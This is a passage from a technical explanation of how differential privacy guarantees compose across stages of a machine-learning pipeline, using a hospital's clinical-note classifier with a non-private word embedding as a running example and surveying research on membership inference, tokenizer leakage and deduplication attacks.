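2. Multiply the matrix of these images by its own transpose, which gives a table of how the pixels vary together, and add Gaussian noise to the table.
3. Compute the 60 main directions from the noisy table and use them to reduce every image from 784 numbers to 60.

In the reference setting, sigma was 7 for the PCA and 4 for the network, and training continued until the two stages together would have exceeded an epsilon of 2 at delta = 0.00001. Leaving out the PCA lowered accuracy by about 2% and made training almost ten times slower.

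Scaling each record to length 1 limits the sensitivity of the hospital's PCA table to 1, so a single Gaussian release computed from all 60,000 records has a log moment of λ(λ+1)/(2σ²). At sigma = 7, the PCA alone has an epsilon of 0.70 and uses as much of the privacy budget as about 32 epochs of training at sigma = 4. A total epsilon of 2 allows about 245 such epochs, so the PCA uses roughly an eighth of that budget. The PCA and the hospital's 100 epochs together have an epsilon of 1.45 if one accountant tracks both stages, and 1.96 if the two stages' epsilons are added. Using only a sample of the records for the PCA, as Abadi and colleagues did, uses less of the budget.

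Mireshghallah, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Domain Adaptation of Semantic Parsers*, split one privacy budget between two models by dividing up the training epochs. They wanted to generate realistic requests to a digital assistant, so that developers could read those instead of what real users had typed. One model generated parse trees, the structured programs that represent requests, and the other wrote a request for a given tree. Both trained on the same private data with the same sigma and clipping norm, and a single accountant set sigma for ten epochs in total. They tried all nine splits of the ten epochs. Two for the trees and eight for the requests worked best, while giving the trees only one epoch made the results much worse.

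They did not split epsilon itself because the total under one accountant is never more than the sum of the stages' epsilons and may be less, which leaves room for more epochs or less noise. At a total epsilon of 3, the two-stage design's output covered 80% of the 25 most common function types in users' requests, compared with 64% for a single model trained with the same budget.

Plain addition is still common, partly because it is simple. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings*, generate synthetic images with five private steps, each with a fifth of epsilon and a fifth of delta:

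- grouping the image embeddings into clusters
- estimating each cluster's mean
- estimating each cluster's spread
- filtering the synthetic embeddings
- filtering the synthetic images

The proof of privacy takes one line, since each of the five steps uses a fifth of the privacy budget, and it holds for any kind of noise. But adding the steps this way probably overstates the total privacy loss by a good deal. If all five steps were single Gaussian releases and their epsilons added up to 8, a single moments accountant covering all five would give an epsilon of about 3.5 for the same noise.

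An equal split also reserves budget for steps that may not need it. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the image filters computed a quality score without looking at the private images, so that step needed no privacy budget and its fifth could have gone to the other steps. But like others in this field, they left their tuning of the number of clusters and the clipping radii out of the total, so the epsilon they state is too low.

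### Stages that use different people's data

If each person's data enters at most one stage, the total epsilon is the largest of the stages' epsilons, not their sum. This rule is called parallel composition. Suppose the hospital trains the embedding on 30,000 patients' notes and the classifier on the other 30,000. Removing one patient then changes the input of only one stage, so the other stage's factor in the proof is exactly 1.

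Splitting the notes between the stages doesn't help the hospital, because random sampling from all the notes already provides the benefit that splitting was meant to bring. With half as many notes and the same batch size, the sampling rate doubles to 0.02, and 100 epochs take 5,000 updates. The accountant's leading term depends on q²T, which is 2 for each stage, the same as for 20,000 updates at q = 0.01. Epsilon is again 1.80, but each stage gets half as many updates and sees half as many patients.

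Parallel composition also fails in ways that are easy to miss:

- One person can be in both parts. Buchholz, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?*, train a generator on one set of location trajectories and guide its output with another. One of their datasets, GeoLife, has 69,504 trajectories from 182 people, about 380 each. Their privacy unit is the trajectory, so the sets are disjoint in the sense that their guarantee needs. But unless the split is by person, most people will have trajectories in both, and for a person the costs add.
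- The split can depend on the data. If the hospital sorts its notes and cuts the list after number 30,000, removing an early note moves number 30,001 into the first half, and both stages change. Assigning each patient to a half by an independent coin flip avoids this.
- Neighbouring datasets can differ by replacing a record. Zhou and colleagues run their five steps separately for each class of image and rely on parallel composition to do so at no extra cost. But their neighbouring datasets have the same size, so a neighbour may have a dog where the original had a cat, which changes two classes at once. If each class's pipeline is private for adding or removing one image, replacing one can cost up to twice epsilon.

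Buchholz and colleagues encountered another form of the last problem. Their training stage's guarantee covers adding or removing a trajectory, but their guiding stage always uses a fixed number of trajectories, so its guarantee covers replacing one. They conclude that they cannot simply combine the two guarantees, even though the stages use disjoint sets of trajectories, and they report them separately. They test the guiding stage at epsilon 20 as well as 10 because 20 under replacement is roughly comparable to the training stage's 10.

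A reader who wants one number can rerun the training stage's accountant for replace-one neighbours and then take the larger of the two epsilons. This is better than converting the training guarantee to replacement, because at epsilon = 10 the conversion multiplies delta by about 22,000, which makes the guarantee useless.

### Budgets chosen during the run

So far, the hospital has fixed the noise and the number of updates for both stages before it starts. It may prefer to train the embedding first, evaluate it, and then decide how much privacy loss to allow for the classifier. The usual composition theorems do not cover this because, under them, the later algorithm can depend on earlier outputs but its epsilon and delta must be fixed beforehand.

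*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced privacy filters and privacy odometers. A filter takes a total budget set in advance, checks before each stage whether that stage would exceed it, and stops the computation if so. An odometer has no preset budget and keeps a running upper bound on the privacy loss so far. Odometers are harder to build, and the paper proves that any valid odometer's bound must sometimes be slightly looser than the bounds from theorems for fixed budgets.

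With basic composition, a filter adds up the epsilons and deltas. *DDUO* (2021), which presents a tool for tracking privacy loss while a program runs, notes that choosing these values along the way gives the same guarantee as fixing them in advance. The first filters for strong composition had worse constants than strong composition with epsilons fixed in advance. Whitehouse and colleagues matched those constants with a filter that stops before √(2 ln(1/δ) × Σ εⱼ²) + ½ Σ εⱼ² would exceed the target epsilon. Each stage must still be private given any earlier outputs, but its epsilon may depend on them.

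For DP-SGD, it is natural to cap the log moment, an approach that Whitehouse and colleagues trace to Feldman and Zrnic's 2021 work on Rényi filters. The hospital could fix lambda at 13 and allow a total log moment of 11.83, which corresponds to the epsilon of 1.80. If the embedding is good enough after 6,000 updates, its training has used 3.55. The remaining 8.28 is enough for 14,000 classifier updates at sigma = 4, or for the planned 10,000 at a sigma of about 3.4. The hospital has to judge the embedding from its differentially private output or on public text, because measuring its quality on the real notes would be another release to count.

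## When one stage has no privacy guarantee

In fact the hospital trained its embedding without noise, so only the classifier on top has an epsilon, 1.26.

### Why the total has no value

Basic composition would give ε₁ + 1.26, where ε₁ is the embedding's epsilon. To see whether ε₁ exists, look at how embedding software starts. It chooses a vocabulary, the list of words that get a row in the table, and usually keeps only words that occur some minimum number of times. Suppose the minimum is five, one patient's note contains the surname Featherstonehaugh five times, and no other note contains it. Let S be the set of all tables with a row for that name. With the note in the data, the program always produces a table in S. Without the note, it never does. The definition of differential privacy then reads

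1 ≤ e^(ε₁) × 0 + δ₁

No ε₁ satisfies this unless δ₁ is 1, a value at which every program meets the guarantee. The random starting values and batch order of ordinary training do not help, because the program fixes the vocabulary before it uses them.

People often write ε = ∞ for such a stage. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *DP²-VAE*, object that this does not rigorously define a non-private procedure. Epsilon is an upper bound, and every procedure satisfies an infinite one, even a program that ignores the notes and always prints the same word. Writing ε = ∞ therefore means only that nobody has proved a finite limit. Under their stricter definition, a procedure is non-private if, for every finite epsilon, some pair of neighbouring datasets gives a Rényi divergence above it. A stage that only lacks a proof may turn out to be harmless once someone analyses it, but the hospital's embedding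 is non-private by this definition, because the datasets with and without the Featherstonehaugh note already give an infinite divergence.

### Releasing the embedding with the classifier

The classifier cannot read a note without the table, so a hospital that hands out the whole model hands out the embedding too. Jiang and colleagues prove that such a release is always non-private, whatever the second stage does. Let P and Q be the distributions of the embedding on D and D′, and let F be the second stage, which sees the notes and the embedding. The divergence of the pair (embedding, classifier) at order a is

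1/(a − 1) × ln E[ (P(Z)/Q(Z))^a × exp( (a − 1) × D_a(F(D,Z) ‖ F(D′,Z)) ) ], with Z drawn from Q

The exponential is the second stage's contribution for a given embedding Z. It is at least 1 because a Rényi divergence is never negative, so leaving it out cannot make the expression larger. The remaining expression is the divergence of the embedding alone. For any chosen epsilon, some pair of datasets makes this divergence exceed epsilon, so the joint divergence of the two stages' outputs exceeds it too.

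The theorem holds whether sigma is 4 or 4,000. The post-processing rule gives the same result more directly. Anyone who receives both parts can discard the classifier, so if the two together had a finite epsilon, the embedding alone would have one too.

Some training programs also let DP-SGD adjust the embedding table. The final table is then the original plus 10,000 noisy updates, but the noise does not guarantee the original table's privacy. With a learning rate of 0.1 and C = 1, the noise adds up to a standard deviation of about 0.067 in each coordinate. The hospital scaled that noise to hide one note's gradient, without accounting for how far one note can move the original table. DP-SGD also doesn't change which words have a row in the table.

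### Releasing only what the classifier produces

The hospital could keep the table on its own server. The attacker would then see only the output of the second stage, so the theorem would no longer apply. Jiang and colleagues give two small examples showing that the whole process may or may not have a privacy guarantee in this case.

- The second stage always outputs the same constant. The release is private, however much the embedding gives away.
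- The second stage outputs the embedding it received and ignores the notes. For any fixed embedding its output does not depend on the notes, so its own epsilon is 0. Run on the hospital's table, it publishes the table.

Both second stages satisfy the condition for adaptive composition with an epsilon of 0, but only one pipeline is private. The second stage's epsilon is therefore not enough to establish whether the whole pipeline is private, and the same is true of the classifier's epsilon of 1.26. Experts make mistakes here too. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy analysis in an earlier version of their paper was incorrect, and they thank Alex Bie and Aaron Roth for pointing it out.

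Keeping the table on the server has a further weakness. Post-processing covers whatever the hospital computes from the noisy gradients alone, but each prediction also uses the embedding, because the server looks up every word of an incoming text in the table. Suppose the software gives all words outside the vocabulary one shared "unknown" vector. An outsider sends the same text twice, once with the name Featherstonehaugh and once with a made-up word in its place. If the name has no row in the table, the two inputs are identical and so are their scores. If it has a row, the scores almost certainly differ. DP-SGD's noise changes both scores, but it cannot make identical inputs score differently and is very unlikely to make different inputs score the same. The test therefore reveals with near certainty that the note was there.

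This attack needs exact scores. With labels alone the leak is slower, but Mahloujifar, Inan and colleagues (2021) show in *Membership Inference on Word Embedding and Beyond* that it does not disappear. They trained word2vec, a common embedding method, on the emails of 30 users from one company, and then a spam classifier on emails from another company, Enron. The attacker saw only the classifier's labels. Words that appear next to each other in the embedding's training text get similar vectors, so the attacker looks for pairs that are similar only if the target's emails were included. The attacker measures similarity indirectly, by appending a word to a document up to five times and recording the labels, because words with similar vectors tend to change the label in the same way.

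The attack guessed membership correctly 65% of the time for a target of 10 sentences and 79% for a target of 1,000, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the classifier was trained on the same emails as the embedding, as the hospital's is, the figures were 77% and 91%. Mahloujifar and colleagues did not train the classifier with DP-SGD, so these higher figures may partly come from the classifier memorizing the emails. Memorization by the classifier cannot have contributed to the 65% and 79%, because in those tests it never saw the target's emails.

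An earlier stage can leak private information even when it passes on no numbers computed from the private records. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) studied pipelines that use private data only to choose which public examples to train on. Models trained only on those public examples still revealed whose records were in the private data. Differentially private versions of the selection step effectively reduced the leak.

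### Where the proof for DP-SGD breaks

The proof behind the 1.26 assumes that leaving out a note removes only that note's clipped gradient from the batch sum. But the program computes each note's gradient from its word vectors, so the gradient also depends on the embedding. Leaving out one note and retraining the embedding changes the embedding table, and with it the gradient of every other note in every batch.

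Clipping still keeps each gradient within length C, so each can change by at most 2C, the distance between two vectors of length C that point in opposite directions. In a batch of 600, the sum can change by up to about 2 × 600 × C = 1,200C, but the moments accountant's calculation uses a limit of C. Sampling also no longer reduces the privacy loss, because the removed note affects even the batches that would never have contained it.

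The worst-case epsilon follows from the formula for Gaussian noise without sampling. With a sensitivity of 1,200C and sigma = 4, one update has a Rényi parameter of a × 1,200² / (2 × 4²) = 45,000 × a at order a. The total over 10,000 updates is 450 million × a. The best order is barely above 1, so epsilon is about 450 million, and e^epsilon has about 195 million digits. Clipping keeps epsilon finite as long as the hospital releases only the classifier's own weights, but the bound is too large to be useful.

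Retraining an embedding without one note will not reverse 600 gradients at once, so the realistic effect is much smaller. It can still matter, because the attacker in the definition knows all the other notes, can compute both embedding tables, and so knows in which direction to look at each update. If every other gradient shifts by the same small vector, the two cases are separated by a total of m standard deviations, where m = √T × (shift of the sum) / (σC). At the hospital's delta, epsilon is then roughly m²/2 + 4.2m. The table counts only this effect.

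| Change in each other gradient | Shift of the batch sum | Total separation m | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2C | 1,200C | 30,000 | 450 million |
| C/100 | 6C | 150 | 11,900 |
| C/1,000 | 0.6C | 15 | 176 |
| C/10,000 | 0.06C | 1.5 | about 7 |
| C/60,000 | 0.01C | 0.25 | about 1 |

The last row is the optimistic case, in which one note out of 60,000 has a one-in-60,000 influence on the embedding table and, through it, on every gradient. Even then, the embedding leaks about as much as the accountant allows for the whole classifier. The shifts in the gradients may not all point the same way, and if their directions were random they would largely cancel. But the hospital has no proof that the shifts cancel or that they are small.

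A smaller version of this problem occurs within a single training stage when one example's gradient depends on the rest of the batch. *Differentially Private Variational Autoencoders with Term-wise Gradient Aggregation* (2020) proves that, for a loss with a term that does not split by example, the sensitivity of DP-SGD is the batch size times C. *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (2026) finds the same growth with batch size in contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing each example with all the others in its batch. One remedy there is to clip the whole batch's gradient once, which caps the sensitivity at 2C. This would not solve the hospital's problem, because the sum could still move by half a standard deviation of the noise in every update, which makes m = 50 and epsilon about 1,500, while the 600 notes together would contribute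 a signal no longer than C.

#### When the earlier stage is provably gentle

A useful bound is possible if changing any one record provably has only a small effect on the earlier stage. In *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024) measure this effect by how many records the stage then processes differently and the furthest that any of them moves. If the product of these two numbers is small, the added privacy loss is also small.

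Filling in missing values with the average is a mild case because one person's data shifts the average only slightly, and the shift affects only records with missing values. When few values are missing, the paper's bound on the Rényi parameter for noisy full-batch gradient descent is about 2.1 times the value without pre-processing, which raises epsilon by less than 50%.

When principal component analysis (PCA) is run without noise, changing one record can move all the others, each by an amount that shrinks as the dataset grows. Hu and colleagues describe the extra privacy loss from their pre-processing steps as typically minimal and constant, but the constant can be large. In their summary table, the Rényi parameter for gradient descent after PCA grows from 2 × a × ε² to 1.05 × a × ε² × (4 + 149/g²), where a is the Rényi order, ε is their noise setting, and g is the difference in share of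 variance between the last direction PCA keeps and the first it drops. Since g cannot exceed 1 for records of length at most 1, the bound is at least 80 times higher, which is equivalent to raising ε roughly ninefold. If g is as small as one over the number of records, the bound is no better than treating the whole dataset as one person's data.

Their results also cover rounding, deduplication and rescaling. None covers a trained word embedding, and such a result is hard to imagine because the vocabulary rule removes a word's entire row, rather than changing it slightly, when the word drops from five occurrences to four.

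### What a vocabulary gives away

Research on tokenizers suggests that a higher minimum count is only a partial fix. A tokenizer cuts text into the word pieces that a language model reads, and the usual method builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of symbols in a body of text. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* that OpenAI's tokenizers contain the token "davidjl", a Reddit username.

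Tong and colleagues trained tokenizers on text from thousands of websites and tried to infer from the vocabulary alone which sites had been included. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, their best attack reached an AUC of 0.771. (AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.) Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, raised it to 0.875 by concentrating on rare tokens. They explain that common strings enter the vocabulary whether or not a given site took part, so only rare strings are useful evidence, because a rare string may enter only when one site pushes its count over the threshold. The same explanation applies to the hospital's word list.

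They also tested defences against attackers who knew about the defences and adapted. Randomising the order of merges left the AUC at about 0.71. Deleting every token with a count below 64 left it at 0.761, and raising the threshold to 256 lowered it to about 0.59 but removed about 115,000 tokens. No tested defence reduced the AUC to 0.5 for large vocabularies, though Jain and colleagues did not try adding noise to the counts during training.

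A website holds far more text than a patient's note, so these rates do not carry over to single patients. The typical note probably contains no word exactly at the threshold. But differential privacy must cover every patient, and it fails for the patient with the rare surname.

Hiding the vocabulary does not reliably protect it. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, recovered GPT-2's entire vocabulary by querying the model. They gave it a fact, added many copies of a test string as padding, and asked for the fact again. If the string was a single token, the fact stayed within the text the model can read at once. If the string took two tokens, the longer padding pushed the fact out, and the model failed to answer correctly. Recovering the full list took about 820 million queries, but checking how the model splits one string takes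 far fewer. Debenedetti and colleagues see little harm in exposing the usernames in GPT-2's vocabulary, which came from public pages, but warn that the same leak could matter for a tokenizer built on medical records.

Word embeddings trained on clinical notes can reveal patients' names. In *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2020) trained embeddings on 400,000 doctors' notes after removing 99% of the patients' names, to imitate a good but imperfect anonymisation program. The remaining names still had vectors in the embedding table. When the researchers paired the name tokens whose vectors were closest, up to 411 of the 600 closest pairs matched a full name in the notes, although these names were stand-ins for the patients' true ones. Abdalla and colleagues call the overall risk small, estimating that up to 0.6% of patients could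 have their full names exposed and that between 0.02% and 0.15% could have a name linked to a diagnosis. For the hospital's 60,000 patients, that would be up to 360 full names and between 12 and 90 linked diagnoses, if the same rates held for its notes.

### VaultGemma's guarantee starts after the tokenizer

The private language model VaultGemma has the same gap. *VaultGemma* states that the model uses the same "non-private tokenizer" as Google's Gemma 1, Gemma 2 and Gemini models, with about 256,000 entries. The report does not identify the text Google used to build the tokenizer, but Tong and colleagues list Gemini's tokenizer as trained on Gemini's own pretraining data. If some of that text is also in VaultGemma's training data, the epsilon of 2 does not cover what the vocabulary reveals about that text.

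The guarantee also protects only sequences formed "after sampling and packing", that is, after the team has filtered the documents, sampled them into the mixture and packed them into sequences of equal length. A sequence may hold several documents, and a long document may span several sequences. If the program packs documents end to end, removing one shifts the boundaries of every later sequence. The accountant does not include this change because it starts from finished sequences.

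None of this makes the epsilon of 2 false. *VaultGemma* states its privacy unit and says that the tokenizer is non-private. One person's text also affects a vocabulary drawn from trillions of tokens much less than one drawn from 60,000 notes. But someone who reads only "trained from scratch with differential privacy" would wrongly assume that the guarantee covers the text from the moment Google collected it.

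### Deduplication before DP-SGD

Pre-processing can break the guarantee even when it seems to help privacy. Repeated records are easier for a model to memorise, so removing duplicates before training is standard practice, and earlier work had suggested combining it with DP-SGD. Debenedetti and colleagues measured what happens to epsilon when someone does. Their experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs:

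1. They picked one image at random as the target.
2. They made 256 altered images, each similar enough to the target to count as its duplicate, but not similar enough to one another. They gave these images a wrong label and a checkerboard mark to make them easy to memorise.
3. They ran a popular deduplication program on the data, once with the target and once without.
4. They trained 128 models with DP-SGD at each noise level and tested whether the models had learned the altered images.

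If the target is in the dataset, it links all the altered images together, and the program removes them. Otherwise, no two images count as duplicates and they all stay. The two original datasets differ in one image, but the datasets that reach DP-SGD differ in 256.

| Epsilon from the accountant | Epsilon the attack demonstrated |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 7.5 |
| 1.5 | at least 17 |
| 3 | at least 22 |

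The right-hand values are lower limits on the actual epsilon, computed from how often the attack succeeded, and they are 7 to 11 times the stated values. The accountant's epsilon is correct for the deduplicated dataset, but people whose photos might be in the collected dataset want to know the epsilon for that dataset. For a group of 256 records, the rule for k records would allow an epsilon of 256 when the stated value is 1, so the actual epsilon may be higher than the attack showed.

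The attacker in this experiment could add images to the training data. Few outsiders can add to a hospital's records, so the experiment is a poor guide to the hospital's everyday risk. But it is a fair test of the guarantee, which must hold even if the attacker controls every record except the target's. Hu and colleagues bound the privacy loss from deduplication for well-behaved data, and find that their bound also breaks down when one record connects many others, as it does here.

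A variant of this attack works on text, including patient notes. Deduplication programs for text often delete any run of k tokens that appears in more than one document. Suppose an attacker knows the wording of a hospital form but not the diagnosis on one patient's copy. For each possible diagnosis, the attacker plants a set of strings that overlap the form's wording with that diagnosis filled in. All the strings for one diagnosis sit between the same two marker phrases. If the guess is right, the program deletes the overlapping part and leaves the two markers side by side. A language model trained on the result assigns that joined phrase a higher probability than the joined phrases for the other diagnoses, so the attacker can infer the diagnosis.

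Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because leaving duplicates in does more harm in practice. If the hospital removed copied passages from its notes before training, it has one more stage to account for, because the 1.26 applies to the cleaned notes.

### What the 1.26 still protects

The DP-SGD proof needs an embedding that stays the same when one record changes. Wherever that is true, the classifier's guarantee holds in full.

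The accountant's epsilon for the classifier's training run applies to a patient whose note was not used to make the embedding. Suppose the hospital finishes the embedding table, then adds 5,000 notes from new patients and trains the classifier on all 65,000. Removing one of the new notes doesn't change the table, so the epsilon applies to each new patient. The hospital could also publish the embedding, which is like public data for these patients. No patient in the running example is in this position, because all 60,000 notes were used to make the table.

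The exemption doesn't apply to a new patient who has an older note among the 60,000. It also doesn't apply if the hospital used the new notes to count words for the vocabulary, find duplicates, or decide which of several embeddings to keep. If the hospital rebuilds the table every month from all its notes, the exemption lasts only until the next rebuild.

The guarantee also holds for information that the embedding never used. Word2vec and similar methods use only text, while the classifier learns from a label attached to each note, such as a billing code. Changing one patient's code does not change the embedding table and affects only that patient's gradients. But changing a label replaces one gradient with another, so the larger replace-one epsilon applies, about 2.0 with a numerical accountant.

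The 1.26 guarantee protects the fact that a note was in the classifier's training set, if the note would have been in the embedding's data either way. This matters when the classifier is trained on only some of the notes. If the hospital had built the embedding table from every ward's notes but trained the classifier only on the oncology ward's, the guarantee would limit what the classifier reveals about whose notes it was trained on.

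For both kinds of information, the embedding must not have learned the same thing in another way. The hospital must not have chosen the table that best predicted these patients' codes, since that choice depends on the codes. The text must not reveal the diagnosis either, but many notes state it in words that the embedding has learned from, so the guarantee for the label protects only the code that a clerk attached to the note.

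## Repairing the pipeline or narrowing the claim

No amount of noise in the classifier's training can provide a privacy guarantee for an embedding made without noise. The hospital can make the embedding another way, prove that any one patient's data barely affects it, leave it out of the release, or narrow its privacy claim.

### Taking the embedding from public data

A table made from public text stays the same whether or not a patient's note is in the data, as the proof for DP-SGD requires. The epsilon of 1.26 then holds for all 60,000 patients, and the hospital can publish the table along with the classifier.

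Abadi and colleagues took this approach in 2016. For CIFAR-10, they trained the layers that detect local patterns on CIFAR-100, a separate set of photographs that they treated as public, and then trained only the later layers with noise. For language models, they suggested using pretrained word2vec or GloVe vectors. Zhou and colleagues do the same with CLIP, a newer public image model that turns each private photograph into 768 numbers. This step uses none of the privacy budget because CLIP was not trained on the private set.

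A few common habits would bring the private notes back in:

- Loading only the rows for words that occur in the notes, to save memory. The loaded rows then form a vocabulary made from the notes, and a rare surname can show up in it again.
- Trying several public tables on the notes and keeping the best one, without counting those runs.
- Adjusting the table to the notes without noise before DP-SGD starts.

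Pretraining on public data can make a private model much more accurate. On ImageNet, a private classifier pretrained on four billion web images reaches 86.8% accuracy at epsilon = 1, while the best one trained without public data reaches 39% at epsilon = 8. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), who are critics of the method, report these figures in *Position* but doubt that they mean what they seem to.

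#### The objection that public data can be sensitive

Personal information on the web may have been shared for a specific purpose or posted without the person's knowledge. GPT-2, for example, learned the phone number of a man who had included it in a report to the government years earlier, and it also trained on a leaked transcript of a private chat. Tramèr and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with an epsilon of 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. If the man types his name, the model completes it with his phone number. The company can truthfully answer that its guarantee covers only the messages, but that is unlikely to satisfy him.

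Tramèr and colleagues disagree with the reply that the harm happened when the number went online, before anyone trained a model. They argue that a model spreads the information far beyond the place where someone posted it, and compare this to doxxing, which harms people even when each detail was already public. They also disagree that the field only needs to explain its guarantees better, because people already find differential privacy hard to understand without having to sort their own data into protected and unprotected kinds. *VaultGemma* agrees with the critics, warning that private fine-tuning of an ordinary model can create "a false sense of security".

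This objection is weaker for the hospital than for the imagined company, because a table of word vectors cannot complete a sentence, though its word list may contain names. The hospital can also choose its data source. Tramèr and colleagues suggest carefully edited text such as Wikipedia, or data whose owners agreed to this use, but leave open whether such sources work equally well. The hospital could also start from VaultGemma, whose pretraining has its own guarantee for each sequence, but whose accuracy is that of an older generation of models.

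A subtler problem arises when the public and private data overlap. Suppose a patient's case history also appears in a published article that was used to train the public table. The theorem remains true, since removing the hospital's copy does not change the table, but it no longer limits what the model reveals about that patient, because the published copy has no protection. In *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark for private text generation, about half the training samples in one of the "private" datasets also appeared in a public web corpus. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, avoided the problem by choosing a base model whose training set is known and openly available, and fine-tuning it only on articles written after that set's cut-off date.

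#### The objection that benchmarks flatter public data

Every class in CIFAR-10 also exists in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet can already recognize cats before private training begins. CLIP reaches 96.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without using any of the dataset's training images, which is perfect privacy by definition. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that such tests measure progress in general image recognition and provide little evidence about private learning. Medical data may be unlike anything on the web, and one large web-trained model scored 59.6%, slightly better than guessing, on a set of medical images called PCam.

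The evidence since then is mixed. A later version of their paper cites work on chest X-rays, where public pretraining followed by private fine-tuning came close to the best non-private results. They add that the X-ray work did not include private training from scratch, so it is hard to tell how much the public data contributed. In *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025), which studies tabular data, pretraining on real public data raised the AUC of private classifiers by 0 to 0.11, depending on the dataset and settings.

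Results on hospital notes look less favourable. Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, fine-tuned a public language model with one billion parameters on 44,778 hospital discharge summaries to predict the 50 most common diagnosis codes. They measured micro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly assigned codes. The model scored 0.52 without noise, but with DP-SGD it scored 0.26 at epsilon = 2 and 0.30 at epsilon = 6. DP-SGD therefore lowered the score by 40% to 50% even with public pretraining, on data very similar to the hospital's.

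The result may be somewhat pessimistic, because they adjusted only about half a million of the model's weights and cut every summary off after 512 tokens. It also covers a smaller unit than the hospital's. They clipped the gradient of each summary, so their epsilon applies to one hospital stay, and a patient with three stays has a weaker guarantee.

Tramèr and colleagues also point out that the best public models are often too large to run locally, so users must send their data to someone else's servers. A word table avoids this. If the hospital called a commercial embedding service, it would send the provider all 60,000 notes, and no epsilon would describe that disclosure.

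### Training the embedding on other patients

The hospital can keep clinical vocabulary by building the embedding table from notes it doesn't use to train the classifier. Suppose it assigns 10,000 patients at random to the embedding and the other 50,000 to the classifier. With the same batch size, sigma and number of epochs, the sampling rate rises to 0.012 and the number of updates falls to about 8,300. The moments accountant then gives an epsilon of 1.38 instead of 1.26, a slightly weaker guarantee for the 50,000 patients.

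The privacy guarantee does not cover the 10,000 patients, whose word list and vectors are released with the model. If the rates Abdalla and colleagues estimated for clinical embeddings held here, up to 60 of them could have their full names exposed, even after a good anonymisation program had been run.

Parallel composition gives them no guarantee, because it takes the larger of the two stages' epsilons, and the embedding stage has no finite epsilon. The arrangement is defensible only if these patients knowingly agreed to it. Tramèr and colleagues warn about how requests for consent are worded. Someone who agrees to share data "to help improve this product" probably expects the developer to see it, but may not expect any other user to be able to extract it.

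It also fails for any patient who appears in both groups, which is likely if the hospital uses its archive of old notes for the embedding.

### Training the embedding with differential privacy

If every stage adds noise, every patient has a finite epsilon for the whole release. For two stages at the hospital's settings, a moments accountant shared across both gives an epsilon of 1.80. That figure assumes that the word list came from a source that reveals nothing about the patients, and ensuring this requires a separate step.

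#### Choosing the words privately

A guarantee for the vectors does not cover the word list. Withholding the list is not much of a solution because the numbers are hard to interpret without it, as *Membership Inference Attacks and Privacy in Topic Modeling* (2024) points out for topic models.

The standard remedy is differentially private set union, which Gopi, Gulhane and colleagues (2020) study in *Differentially Private Set Union*. For the hospital, the basic version works as follows:

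1. Take at most 100 distinct words from each note. Removing a note then changes at most 100 counts by 1 each, which moves the whole list of counts by a distance of √100 = 10.
2. Count how many notes contributed each word, and add Gaussian noise. With sigma = 7, the noise has a standard deviation of 70.
3. Keep only the words whose noisy count exceeds a threshold. A word from a single note has to stay below it almost always. With a threshold of 394, the chance that any of one patient's 100 words gets through on its own is about one in a million, and the hospital adds this to delta.

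This raises the epsilon of the pipeline from 1.80 to 1.94, at a total delta of 0.000011. The bigger drawback is the loss of words. A word must come from nearly 400 of the 60,000 notes to have a 50% chance of entering the table, which protects the patient called Featherstonehaugh but also removes rare diseases and drugs. Gopi, Gulhane and colleagues propose a refinement that keeps more words at the same epsilon by letting each person's contribution depend on what earlier people contributed.

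The limit per note and the noise are both necessary. Jain and colleagues tested tokenizer defences, and limiting each website's contribution without adding noise was among those that failed.

*Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) describes the usual algorithms for finding frequent words in an unlimited set of strings as needing a separate and large privacy budget. Using a published medical dictionary instead requires no privacy budget. The hospital can give every entry a row in the embedding table, whether or not the word occurs in its notes, and use the whole budget for the vectors.

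#### What the noise does to rare words

Even with a good word list, the vectors for rare words will be poor. For example, if a word occurs in 30 notes, those notes contribute about 3,000 clipped gradients over 100 epochs. Each gradient has a length of at most C, so together they can move the word's vector by at most 3,000C before the learning rate is applied. If the vector has 100 numbers, the noise adds up to a standard deviation of 400C in each, which gives it a typical length of 4,000C. The noise is therefore larger than the strongest possible signal, and the real signal is much weaker because each note's gradient is spread over hundreds of words.

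Recent experiments with language models show the same pattern. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with six billion parameters on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then used it to generate articles and checked the individual claims. The table shows the average share of correct claims on two sets of topics. Most of the AI topics were too recent to be covered in the base model's training data.

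| Training | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without noise | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at epsilon = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at epsilon = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Not fine-tuned | 32.9% | 52.1% |

At epsilon = 8, the privately trained model knew no more about the new topics than it did without any training. Privately trained models learned a fact only if it recurred several times, and under stricter privacy budgets they failed to learn even much more frequent facts. They also wrote false statements in place of the facts they had missed.

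Ramesh and colleagues found that private pretraining, as in VaultGemma, lost more accuracy than private fine-tuning. This matters for the hospital because a private embedding is a small-scale form of private pretraining.

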